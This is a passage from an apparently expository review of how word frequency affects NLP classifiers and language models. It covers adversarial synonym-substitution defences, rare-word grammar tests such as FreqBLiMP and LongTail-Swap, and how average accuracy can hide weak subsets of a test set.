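| Frequency-based, word pairs | 89.1% | 69.3% | 92.9% | 85.5% |

Counting words worked about as well as calculating which changes would hurt the classifier most, and on IMDB it preserved more accuracy on the original reviews. The word-pair method's small lead over the gradient method under attack comes mostly from BERT, where it averaged 66.3% against 62.3%. The gradient method was slightly better for the LSTM.

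Both kinds of training also raised confidence in the true class on versions of the IMDB reviews with rarer words, as one would expect if the problem were too little training on rare words.

### What the training results say about cause

Training on rare wording clearly helps, but it also exposes a classifier to several wordings of every text. The classifier may learn that "dull", "boring" and "vapid" all belong in negative reviews, which would make it more robust whichever of them was rare. The published comparison lacks the most useful control, a classifier trained on blends that shift weight towards *common* synonyms. If that classifier resisted attacks equally well, the variety of wordings would explain the improvement.

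Lu and colleagues found that gradient-based training also increased the share of less common n-grams in the training data, even though it uses no frequency counts. Changes that raise the classifier's error therefore tend to make the wording less common, which is one piece of evidence that the two methods have something in common.

The base rate is a problem here too, because the original word in a blend is usually the most common candidate. Moving weight to almost any other word will therefore make the words in the training data rarer. A program that adjusted the weights at random would probably flatten the distribution too. To show a special link between error and rarity, the gradient method would have to flatten it more than random adjustment does.

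Word pairs beat single words in all 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack, though often by less than a point. In a separate experiment on AG News, Lu and colleagues added frequency-lowering texts to the training set and measured accuracy under PWWS. Accuracy was highest for word pairs and declined for runs of three and four words. They argue that nearly every substitution lowers the frequency of a long run, so choosing substitutions that lower it is much the same as choosing them at random.

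The success of word-pair counts does not necessarily strengthen the case for rarity as a cause. Low pair counts also pick out common words that do not fit their context, such as "stunning" in place of "impressed", which single-word counts miss. Training that favours low pair counts therefore exposes a classifier to such words, including synonyms in the wrong sense. Attack programs produce many such substitutes, so this training would improve robust accuracy even if rarity itself were harmless.

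### Defences of 2025 and 2026

Newer defences have mostly moved away from word frequency. Enhos and colleagues, for example, ran many attacks on film reviews, starting from the 200 most common content words, and recorded which substitutions changed the label. When one of the known harmful words appears in a new review, their defence puts back the word it usually replaces and takes a majority vote over the possible versions. The term called "frequency" in their formula is the share of a word's substitutions that changed a label with a particular synonym, not a measure of how rare the synonym is.

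This defence altered only 22.1% of the attacked words, far fewer than FGWS did, but 78.7% of its changes restored the exact original. BERT's F1 score was higher with this defence than with FGWS for all four attacks tested, for example 97.4 compared with 90.6 for TextFooler. Part of that advantage comes from using a version of TextFooler to build the record of substitutions that have caused errors. Still, that record was more useful than knowing which words are rare.

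Enhos and colleagues also report that harmful substitutions rarely work in reverse. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can turn a positive label negative, but the reverse does not necessarily turn a negative label positive. The substitutions that turned positive labels negative had only about a 5% overlap with the reversed versions of those that turned negative labels positive. Enhos and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry arises partly because some words are rare. But they started their search from very common words, so they had much less chance of finding harmful substitutions that replaced a rare word.

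Two other recent methods limit how strongly a classifier can react to any change in its input. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate an upper bound M_j on how fast an output can change as the j-th number in the input changes. If a substitution changes those numbers by δ_j, the output can change by at most:

M_1 |δ_1| + M_2 |δ_2| + … 

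Training then penalises large values of M. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a second penalty, on curvature, which is how quickly that rate of change varies. Neither method uses word frequency. The table gives accuracy on original IMDB reviews and under the PWWS attack.

| Training | CNN, original | CNN, under PWWS | LSTM, original | LSTM, under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.7% | 0.6% | 89.1% | 0.2% |
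| Bound on rate of change (2025) | 90.2% | 76.3% | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Bounds on rate and curvature (2026) | 79.4% | 80.3% | 88.4% | 86.1% |

The CNN trained with both bounds seems to do better under attack than on the original reviews because Bouri and colleagues measure accuracy under attack only on texts that the classifier first labelled correctly. This way of counting matters most on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, where the second penalty lowered the CNN's accuracy on original texts to 63.3%. The CNN kept 88.6% of its correct labels under the PWWS attack, so its accuracy over all questions would be about 56%. The 2025 method scored 66.2% under the same attack. If that figure covers all questions, the 2025 method was better, but if it covers only questions first labelled correctly, its overall accuracy was about 48%.

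These results show that a defence can work well without word counts, but they do not show that rarity is harmless. The bound depends on both the classifier's sensitivity, M, and the distance between the old and new word vectors, δ. *FRAGE* found that the vectors of rare words often lie far from those of their common synonyms, so rare substitutes could do more damage by making δ larger. Reducing M would protect a classifier from rare substitutes even if the defence did not identify them. Testing this explanation would require reporting the accuracy gains separately for rare and common substitutes.

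Common substitutes remain a threat after adversarial training. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* used substitutes that a language model suggested to fit the context, with no preference for rare words. They changed nearly all the labels that an adversarially trained RoBERTa assigned on a fact-checking dataset. But few of the altered texts kept their meaning, so many of the new labels may have been reasonable.

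## Whether large language models still depend on word frequency

Most of the classifiers in these experiments are small by current standards. A large language model trains on hundreds of billions or trillions of words, so it has probably processed "insipid" many thousands of times, even if film reviewers seldom use it. This could mean that the problem is obsolete, or that pretraining only moves it to words that are rare in the larger corpus and to tasks that depend on exactly how one word is used.

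### What size and training do for rare words

Some of the best evidence for the first view comes from research on reading. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) studied why larger language models are worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. For four families of models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, they measured each word's surprisal, −log₂ of the probability the model gives the word in its context. They then sorted the words into five groups by frequency.

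The larger models predicted the rarest fifth of words much better than the smaller models did, while size made less difference for common words. People slow down at rare words, so the larger models predicted them too well to resemble human readers.

Saved copies of the Pythia models show how this develops over 143,000 training steps, or about 300 billion tokens. In the first 256 steps, models of every size mainly learned to predict frequent words. Size made little difference until about step 1,000. From step 2,000, the larger models kept improving on rare words while the smaller ones slowed down. The larger models also made more use of distant context, since their predictions of rare words worsened more when Oh and colleagues cut the context to the last few dozen tokens.

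Larger language models depend less on word frequency, but they still depend on it. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that models give to sentences with people's judgements of how acceptable the sentences are. Rare words lower a sentence's probability much more than they lower its acceptability to people, so researchers usually correct for word frequency. An older formula fixes the size of this correction in advance, but Tjuatja and colleagues estimated it from the data. Larger models needed a smaller correction, though every model still needed a significant one.

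Language models can also do worse when the task itself is rare. According to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better than five other language models on unusual versions of familiar tasks. But when the answer was an improbable piece of text, o1 still decoded a common type of cipher more accurately than a rare one. This is evidence that rarity can matter in particular tasks, though here the task was rare, rather than a word in the question.

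Predicting a rare word is also different from knowing what it means. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested knowledge of meaning directly by asking models to define 429 rare English words and, separately, to use each in a sentence. They studied compressed models, which store each parameter with fewer bits so they fit on an ordinary computer.

At the strongest compression, about 2.6 bits per parameter instead of 16, usable models with fewer than two billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of their correct definitions, while most models with more than three billion kept nearly all of theirs. Before compression, one small model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. After compression, it generated a response saying that "dirge" was not an official English word, but also produced the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

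Singh and colleagues also tested 100 common words. All eight small models compared lost more definitions of rare words than of common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Small models therefore seem to retain the meanings of rare words less securely. The experiment does not show how often a full-precision model lacks a meaning. The damage was also far milder at more usual levels of compression, and models with at least a billion parameters kept their definitions in one popular 4-bit format.

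### A grammar test at three levels of word frequency

White and Arase posted *FreqBLiMP* in September 2026. It extends BLiMP, an older test made of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical sentence and one that contains a mistake. For example, "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" is grammatical, but changing "these" to "this" makes it ungrammatical.

The test covers 67 grammatical contrasts, with 1,000 pairs for each contrast at each of three frequency levels. White and Arase chose the nouns, verbs and adjectives by their Zipf values in a general word list. Common words had values of 3.5 to 5.5, rare words 2.4 to 3.2, and very rare words 1.2 to 2.2. The most frequent of the very rare words occur about once in six million words.

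These sentences are newly generated, so a common sentence and its very rare counterpart differ in meaning. This avoids the problem of synonyms in the wrong sense, because only the grammatical contrast has to be preserved. It also means the results measure grammatical judgment, not how a classifier responds to a synonym.

White and Arase scored the models in two main ways. The first uses the log probability of the whole sentence:

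LP(s) = log p(first token) + log p(second token given the first) + …

The model is correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher LP. In the second method, the prompt asks whether each sentence is grammatically acceptable. If the model gives probability p_Y to "Yes" and p_N to "No" as its next word, the sentence's score is:

P_yes = p_Y / (p_Y + p_N)

Again, the grammatical sentence should score higher. The table shows accuracy on common words and the change, in percentage points, when the words were very rare. All seven models are base models, pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions.

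| Base model | Likelihood, common words | Change | Yes/no, common words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 78.3% | −1.9 | 56.4% | −7.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6% | −2.6 | 81.9% | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.7% | −1.9 | 80.7% | −2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.9% | −1.4 | 85.0% | −4.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5% | −0.8 | 74.9% | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1% | −0.6 | 82.9% | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.3% | −1.6 | 86.6% | −1.6 |

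When the models were scored by likelihood, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, much less than the sharp decline in *LongTail-Swap* (2025), another test of rare words. When the models were asked yes/no questions, the drops were mostly larger, at 1.6 to 7.0 points. The 7.0-point drop was for the smallest Gemma model, which was barely better than chance at answering the question even with common words.

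The average log probability per word was 2.58 lower in sentences with the rarest words than in sentences with the most common ones, which is about a 13-fold drop in probability per word if the logarithms are natural. But a rare word usually lowers the probability of both sentences in a pair, so the grammatical sentence can still be the more probable one.

Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy on rare words. When measured by likelihood, accuracy fell less for the larger Llama model but more for the larger Gemma and Qwen models. Under yes/no questioning, Llama-3.1-70B lost more than Llama-3.1-8B, although it was still slightly more accurate on very rare words. The three instruction-trained models also lost 1.2 to 4.5 points under yes/no questioning, so training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. Larger models are better at predicting rare words, but their grammatical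 judgements are not always less sensitive to them.

### Contrasts that depend on a particular word

The overall averages combine large falls with some gains. The next table gives yes/no accuracy for selected contrasts, averaged over six base models. It leaves out the Gemma model that scored close to chance.

| Contrast | Common words | Change with very rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronoun that must match the nearer noun | 90.5% | −17.9 |
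| Passive with "by" | 91.4% | −15.1 |
| Verb used without its object | 87.0% | −14.4 |
| Passive without "by" | 93.5% | −13.5 |
| Verb meaning to cause an event | 93.1% | −9.2 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 82.3% | +5.0 |
| Clause with a missing subject | 80.2% | +6.3 |
| Clause with a missing subject, longer version | 75.5% | +7.3 |

One reflexive example with common words is "This ex-husband feels the daughter would conduct herself". "Herself" has to refer to the daughter, so swapping the two nouns makes the sentence wrong. Another example uses the very rare words "songster" and "bhikkhuni", a Buddhist nun. The grammatical rule is the same, but the model can apply it only if it has learned that a bhikkhuni is a woman. It also has to treat a songster as a man, which not every reader would accept.

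The passive contrasts require similar knowledge about verbs. People can be "lugged" by someone but not "lolled", because "loll" does not normally take an object. The spelling of "loll" doesn't show this, so a model has to learn it from examples of the verb, which are few when the verb is very rare.

Subject-verb agreement is different because the clue is usually visible in the sentence. In "A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes", the ending of "chafes" matches the singular subject "yokel". A model can use this match even if it has learned little about what "chafe" means.

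Common words can also mislead a model. In one sentence about a lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants, the correct verb is "has", but "sergeants" comes right before it and "sergeants have" is a familiar sequence. The very rare version uses "zombis" instead, and "zombis have" is less likely to mislead. White and Arase found that, measured by likelihood, a misleading noun of this kind lowered accuracy by a median of 24.3 points across the seven base models with common words and 17.1 points with very rare ones.

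They also checked whether splitting words into subwords could explain the overall decline. The very rare sentences had about as many words as the common ones but averaged 14.0 tokens instead of 9.7. When they compared only pairs of similar token length, the average fall by likelihood was 2.4 points, up from 1.5 before matching. Matching left only about a third of the pairs, so the two figures describe different sets of sentences, but there is no sign that token length caused the decline.

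Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about compression. The size of a model's tokeniser vocabulary had almost no correlation (0.12) with how well the model kept rare definitions, while its number of parameters had a correlation of 0.72. Among three Qwen2.5 models with the same tokeniser, the one with 1.5 billion parameters lost 66.6% of its definitions and the one with 7 billion lost 3.6%. Misleading splits can still harm individual words, as they did in BERT.

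Rare words also create unusual combinations. In the very rare sentences, 86.3% of related word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occurred together in a large corpus of American English, compared with 17.7% in the common sentences. But when White and Arase compared sentences at the same frequency level, accuracy was only 2.2 points higher for those with the most familiar combinations than for those with the least familiar. Unusual combinations therefore explain little of the 15-point fall.

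Sentiment classification is probably more like the passive contrasts than the agreement ones, because no grammatical ending marks "insipid" as a complaint. But a review usually contains other clues to the writer's opinion, while each pair in *FreqBLiMP* may depend on a single word, so scores cannot be assumed to fall by the same amount on both tasks.

### How people did on the same sentences

If very rare words make the sentences ambiguous, a model's lower accuracy may reflect a flaw in the test. White and Arase had three native English speakers judge 720 pairs covering 12 of the 67 contrasts. They chose eight of the contrasts because the models' accuracy had declined on them and three because it had stayed stable. The annotators could pick a sentence or say that they could not decide.

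| | Common words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Declining contrasts: people correct, when they decided | 97.7% | 87.7% |
| Declining contrasts: people could not decide | 15.6% | 32.5% |
| Declining contrasts: models correct | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Declining contrasts: models correct, on pairs that people supported | 92.6% | 88.4% |
| Stable contrasts: people correct, when they decided | 98.4% | 98.4% |
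| Stable contrasts: models correct | 90.4% | 92.8% |

People also did worse on the contrasts where the models' accuracy fell. They chose an answer and got it right about 59% of the time with very rare words, compared with about 82% with common words. If the undecided annotators had guessed at random, their accuracy would have been roughly 90% with common words and 75% with very rare ones, a larger drop than the models had. The comparison is rough because the models had no option to abstain, but it gives no reason to think that rare words reduce accuracy more for models than for people.

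White and Arase then kept only the pairs for which at least two of the three annotators had chosen the intended sentence. On those pairs, the models' drop was 4.2 points instead of 6.7. Faulty or ambiguous sentences may therefore account for over a third of the original drop, and the rest seems to reflect a real difficulty with rare words.

Even that division is uncertain, because the filter also removes good sentences with words the annotators did not know. When annotators could not decide on a very rare declining pair, they blamed unknown words 53.8% of the time. They did not know "Opa", for instance, which means a grandfather and takes "himself". Discarding such items makes the test easier as well as fairer, so 4.2 points could understate the effect on valid sentences. White and Arase also used different sentences at each frequency level. With only 15 pairs per contrast at each level,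 they treat the check as an audit of the test's quality.

### Language models as classifiers

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how large language models classify sentiment, topic or toxicity with rare and with common wording. Hongyuan Lu and colleagues reworded multiple-choice questions, which are similar in form to classification, but those questions test everyday knowledge. Researchers who did test language models as classifiers chose words for reasons other than frequency.

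Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, tested adversarial word substitutions on six models. On IMDB, Llama 3 labelled 92% of the original reviews correctly, and the attacks changed 97% to 100% of those correct labels, usually by altering about a tenth of the words or fewer. They changed only about 70% of the correct labels from DeBERTa, a much smaller relative of BERT. A larger model is therefore not necessarily safer from synonyms chosen to fool it. But the attacks took their synonyms from WordNet without controlling for frequency, so the experiment cannot show whether the labels changed because the new words were rare or because they were bad synonyms.

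*CluCERT* (2025) describes another test of language models on SST-2 and AG News, with up to 1,000 altered versions of each text. It takes substitutes from WordNet, embedding neighbours and specialised word lists, and again does not appear to control for frequency. Experiments like these could provide evidence about frequency with little extra work if each substitute were labelled with its frequency.

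Content moderation is a more extreme case because a newly coined insult does not appear in the pretraining data at all. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026), a paper on Chinese slang, notes that few researchers have studied how to detect toxic new words and that frequent retraining is impractical for moderation systems. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025) reports that one method of finding drug slang missed "meth" because BERT splits it into two pieces, and that sellers could evade another method by using common words as code.

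The closest thing to a frequency-controlled classification test uses the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) observed that when the second sentence does follow, its verb tends to be more common than the verb in the first, because general words are usually more common than specific ones. For example, "She whispered to him" implies "she talked to him", and "talk" is more common than "whisper".

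They divided a dataset into pairs that fit this pattern and pairs that reverse it. The table shows each model's AUC, the percent chance that it scores a randomly chosen "follows" pair above a randomly chosen "does not follow" pair. Random guessing would score 50. The fine-tuning used a separate set of inference examples.

| Model | Usual pattern | Reversed pattern | Usual pattern, fine-tuned | Reversed pattern, fine-tuned |
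|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

All four models did worse on pairs that reversed the pattern, by 8 to 14 points before fine-tuning and 16 to 25 after. Fine-tuning raised Mistral's score by 18 points on pairs that fit the pattern and by less than 2 on the others. The training seems to have taught the model a shortcut based on frequency as much as any skill at inference.

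This would be a different problem from failing to understand a rare word. A model that knows both verbs could still be more likely to judge that the second sentence follows when its verb is the more common one. Replacing that verb with a rarer synonym should then push the model towards "does not follow", and doing the same in the first sentence should push it towards "follows". Cheng and colleagues sorted existing pairs rather than substituting words, so that prediction is untested. The reversed pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to frequency.

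### Cases where rare words do little harm

Replacing words with synonyms barely affects some classifiers. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors of machine-written text on documents with about a fifth of their words replaced by synonyms. Two of the detectors were trained classifiers, and the other seven used a language model's probabilities to measure how predictable a text was.

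The trained classifiers' AUC, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly changed, falling by 0.008 for RADAR and 0.028 for a version of RoBERTa. It fell more for two probability-based detectors, by 0.181 for Binoculars and 0.290 for another. Shill and Nandi explain that machine-written text consists largely of probable words, so less likely synonyms make it look more human. They think the trained classifiers respond to style and word choice, which synonyms mostly preserve.

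The trained detectors caught fewer machine-written texts after the alterations, even though their AUC changed little. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, RADAR caught 24% of the original machine-written texts and 16% of the altered ones. RoBERTa's detection rate fell from 23% to 17%. Each detector therefore missed at least a quarter of the texts it had caught before they were altered.

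Shill and Nandi did not control the frequency of the synonyms, though most were probably rarer than the words they replaced. Their result is still good evidence that a classifier can rank texts almost as well after many of the words change. It may not apply to sentiment classification, because signs of machine writing are spread across a whole document, whereas one or two words can decide whether a short review is favourable.

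Very common words can even be harder to recognise than rare ones. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, had a simple classifier identify a word from BERT's representation of it in a sentence. The classifier chose among 1,000 candidates and had learned from only one other example of each. Its error rate was 42% for words that occurred more than 10 million times in BERT's training data, but only 3% for those occurring between 100 and 1,000 times.

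One likely reason is that common words have more meanings, so their representations vary more between sentences. Words with more than ten senses in WordNet had an error rate of 34%, compared with 4% for words with a single sense. Words that BERT splits into pieces were also easier to identify, with an error rate of 4%, compared with 17% for whole words.

These results count against the idea that BERT's representations of rare words are vague or interchangeable. But a representation can be distinctive without capturing the word's meaning. BERT might easily distinguish "histrion" from 999 other words and still not connect it with "actor", as a classifier needs to when one replaces the other.

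The number of meanings may matter more than frequency itself. In *The power of context* (2026), a study of near-synonyms in Hindi, a classifier also made more errors on the more frequent words. The correlation disappeared when the researchers left out the 50 words with the most errors.

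## How an average score can hide rare-word errors

A classifier can be weak on rare words and still score well on a standard test. In discussing their film-review experiment, Lu and colleagues remark that poor handling of rarely seen wording has only a minor effect on metrics designed for a broad range of data. They give no calculation, but a short one supports the remark and also shows how a ranking can favour the classifier that is worse on rare words.

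### The arithmetic of slices

A slice is a defined subset of a test set, such as the texts whose label depends on a rare word. If the slices cover the whole test set without overlapping, overall accuracy is:

accuracy = s_1 a_1 + s_2 a_2 + … + s_K a_K

Here s_k is slice k's share of the test set and a_k is the classifier's accuracy on that slice. In an invented example, 4% of the texts depend on a rare word.

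| Classifier | Accuracy on the 4% | Accuracy on the other 96% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 93.60% |
| B | 40% | 96% | 93.76% |

Classifier B has the higher average score, although it gets most of the rare-word texts wrong. Those texts make up only 4% of the test set, so a one-point gain on the other 96% offsets a 24-point loss on rare words. Even a classifier that failed on every rare-word text would lose at most 4 points overall.

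On 10,000 texts, classifier A would make 640 errors, 160 of them on rare-word texts. Classifier B would make 624, 240 of them on rare-word texts. Chance could easily explain the overall difference of 16 errors, but not the difference of 80 on rare-word texts.

Zhang (2026), in *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, found a real case in a different task, forming the past tense of Japanese verbs. Zhang trained two kinds of network five times each, and both averaged about 97% accuracy. Verbs whose stems end in "e" and whose past tense has a doubled consonant made up 37 of the 3,958 verbs in the data (0.9%), but accounted for 16 of one network's 53 errors and 22 of the other's 51.

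Zhang divides a group's share of the errors by its share of the data and calls the result the disparity ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the two shares are equal. The ratios for these verbs were about 34 and 48, compared with 6.3 for classifier A and 9.6 for classifier B in the invented example.

The published ratios are probably too high, because Zhang counts errors in the test sets but takes the 0.9% from the whole dataset. Each test set held about a tenth of the verbs, so five proportional test sets would together contain 18 or 19 verbs from this group. The second network made 22 errors on verbs from this group, so its test sets must have contained more of them than that. Even if the group's share of the test sets was twice as large as 0.9%, the ratios would still be about 17 and 24.

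Zhang concludes that the structure of the verbs matters as well as their frequency. The verbs resemble a much larger group that adds only the past-tense ending, and the networks' main error was to leave out the doubled consonant, as if the verbs belonged to that group.

### Too few texts to measure

Reporting accuracy on the slice itself would reveal the problem with classifier B, but many test sets contain too few rare-word texts to measure it well. If a classifier has accuracy a on n texts, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

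1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

The table applies this to a slice that makes up 4% of the test set, with an accuracy of 60%.

| Size of test set | Texts in the slice | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (IMDB) | 1,000 | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 400 | 4.8 points |
| 7,600 (AG News) | 304 | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 40 | 15.2 points |

With 40 texts, a measured accuracy of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy from 45% to 75%, so the 20-point difference between classifiers A and B could be luck. A slice of about this size is realistic because researchers often attack only 1,000 test texts to save time, as Lu and colleagues did.

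### When confidence looks right on average

Averages can hide problems with confidence in the same way. Suppose a classifier assigns the true class an average probability of 55% on the 4% of texts that depend on a rare word, and 90% on the rest. The overall average is 88.6%, only 1.4 points lower than if the rare-word texts were left out. Lu and colleagues could see a drop in their CNN's confidence because they made a version of every review in the test set with rarer words. In an unaltered test set, the unaffected texts would have made the drop in the average smaller.

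Calibration error uses a different kind of confidence, the probability a classifier gives to its own *predicted* label. The usual method sorts predictions into groups with similar probabilities and finds the gap between average probability and accuracy in each group. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

If classifier A gave every prediction a probability of 93.6%, all its predictions would fall into one group. Its accuracy is also 93.6%, so its calibration error would be zero. But it would be overconfident by 33.6 points on rare-word texts, where its accuracy is 60%, and underconfident by 1.4 points on the rest. The two errors cancel out because 0.04 × 33.6 equals 0.96 × 1.4.

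Real classifiers give a range of probabilities, so the cancellation is rarely this complete. If A's confidence dropped to 60% on the rare-word texts, those texts would form a separate group, and A would be well calibrated on them. The danger arises when accuracy falls on some texts without a drop in confidence.

There is some evidence of this pattern in language models that answer factual questions. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare information, cites a finding that error rates rise as facts become less popular, with no proportional fall in confidence. It is less clear whether the same is true of text classifiers and rare synonyms. The drop in the CNN's confidence in the true class could mean that it was more hesitant on rarer wording or that it was confidently wrong more often.

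### A test with enough rare words

One solution is to build a test with plenty of examples at every level of frequency. Researchers at Meta did this in *LongTail-Swap*, released in October 2025. They counted words in the models' training text and sorted nouns and verbs into bins for words that occur once, two or three times, four to seven times, and so on up to 512 or more. Another bin holds word forms that never occur in that text, such as an unseen plural.

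A large language model wrote sentences for the words in each bin. The main task, WordSwap, exchanges words between two sentences. For example, swapping the nouns "cat" and "boat" in "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" gives "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". The model under test should assign a higher probability to the original sentences. Two other tasks test word endings and grammatical agreement in a similar way.

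The researchers tested eight kinds of small language model, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. The table shows how far accuracy fell from the most common words to the rarest. It also gives a spread ratio, which is the gap between the best and worst models on the rarest words divided by the gap on the most common words.

| Task | Fall, 10 million words | Fall, 100 million words | Spread ratio, 10 million | Spread ratio, 100 million |
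|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSwap | 31.9 points | 29.1 points | 1.44 | 3.80 |
| Word endings | 19.9 points | 17.5 points | 1.80 | 2.38 |
| Agreement | 12.6 points | 7.9 points | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| All three | 20.8 points | 16.3 points | 1.29 | 2.11 |

After the models had trained on 100 million words, their WordSwap scores were 3.8 times as far apart on the rarest words as on the most common. A test of mostly common words would therefore make the models look more alike than they are. Agreement is a partial exception, probably because visible endings help the models here, as they did in *FreqBLiMP*.

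The researchers also sorted BLiMP, the older grammar test, into the same bins. By their counts for the larger corpus, about two thirds of its 67,000 sentence pairs fall into the bin for the most common words, and only 285 fall into the bin for words that occur once. *LongTail-Swap* has 4,454 pairs in that bin. When they split BLiMP scores by word frequency, the standard error was as high as 20 points, compared with less than 2 points for *LongTail-Swap*.

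A test with few rare words can miss an effect of frequency. For models trained on 100 million words, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.29 on BLiMP but close to 1 on *LongTail-Swap*. For models trained on 10 million words, the correlation on BLiMP was 0.89. More of BLiMP's words are rare in the smaller corpus, so BLiMP's rare-word bins contain more pairs.

These models are tiny by current standards, and they compared sentences instead of classifying them. In much larger models, White and Arase measured overall falls of only a few points. But splitting results by frequency can still miss a problem, because the scoring method also matters. For verbs used without their object, the 14-point fall that White and Arase found with yes/no questions shrank to 1.6 points when they compared sentence probabilities. On another contrast, one model's accuracy fell by 23 points when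 scored by sentence probability but hardly changed with yes/no questions.

### Hidden subsets in medical images

Word frequency is easy to count, but a model can also do poorly on parts of a test set that nobody has thought to check. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in X-rays and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

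One classifier detected pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung, with an AUC of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

Drains appeared in 80% of the positive test cases, so those cases dominated the overall score. The classifier had probably learned to use the drain as a clue. This made it worst at finding untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

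Classifiers often did poorly on small subgroups, but a subgroup's size did not reliably predict performance. A hip-fracture classifier detected 98.1% of all fractures and 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 6% of cases. The figure for subtle fractures has a margin of error of almost 10 points because there were only 38 of them. A classifier for bone and joint X-rays did better than average on images that showed metal implants (an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.91), though these were only 11% of the abnormal cases. It did worst on degenerative joint disease, the largest group at 43%, whose training labels were often wrong.

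A group of test examples with rare words may be easy to classify if the surrounding words make the label obvious, and a group with very common words may be hard for reasons unrelated to frequency.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding weak subsets. Experts can list and label the important subsets in advance, but they may leave some out. Experts can also look for patterns in the errors, which is how the radiologist found the problem with drains, but rare patterns are easy to overlook. Finally, a program can cluster similar cases and compare their error rates. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so the clusters would have hinted at the problem. On the bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely differed in how many images showed implants.

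Later methods have improved on simple clustering. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) grouped images by both their appearance and the classifier's predictions. On chest X-rays, accuracy was below 60% for some groups and near 90% for most. Splitting the same images by patient details such as age and sex did not reveal any group with accuracy that low.

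A method that groups images partly by the classifier's predictions found a group of 738 skin-lesion images on which the classifier was only 5% accurate. Of those lesions, 721 were benign, so the classifier must have called nearly all of them malignant. Because the method uses predictions and malignant lesions are rare, it can collect many of a classifier's false alarms in one group. Such a group is worth examining, but its accuracy is a poor guide to how the classifier would do on a group chosen without using its predictions.

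### Finding weak slices in text

A slice must be more than a collection of errors, because the errors of any classifier form a subset with 0% accuracy. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) therefore requires that a slice's average loss exceed the population average by a chosen amount and that its members be similar enough for people to interpret. Researchers can test a discovery method on data with known weak slices. One measure in *CB-SLICE* (2026) is how many of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice belong to the matching known slice.

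Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tested a method for finding slices of text with some human help. Their program selected online comments to be labeled as inside or outside a given slice, then used the labels to find more members. It usually selected the comments whose membership was most uncertain. Using 250 of about 12,500 labels (2%), the best version identified members of one slice with 85.8% accuracy. Slices with shared vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to find than slices based on how readers had reacted.

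A program that groups texts by meaning would probably put rare-word texts in different groups, because "insipid", "soporific" and "histrion" have little in common except their low counts. But a program can find these texts by looking up each word's frequency, without human labels.

It is harder to find the texts whose label *depends* on a rare word. IMDB reviews are long, so the reviews with at least one rare word might make up nearly the whole test set. Researchers would also have to hide the rare word and check whether the classifier's answer changes, much as Schick and Schütze did with important words. Two classifiers would then be tested on somewhat different sets of texts unless the researchers fixed one set for both.

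### When the average is the right measure

Overall accuracy is the right measure if the test set matches the texts the classifier will be used on and all errors are equally serious. In that case, classifier B would make fewer errors than classifier A. Choosing A for its better handling of rare words would avoid 80 errors on texts with rare words but add 96 on the others.

On this view, a test of rewritten sentences can be misleading because it gives unusual wording far more weight than it has in ordinary writing. A company that tuned its classifier to do well on phrases like "nipponese histrion" might make it worse at classifying the reviews its customers write.

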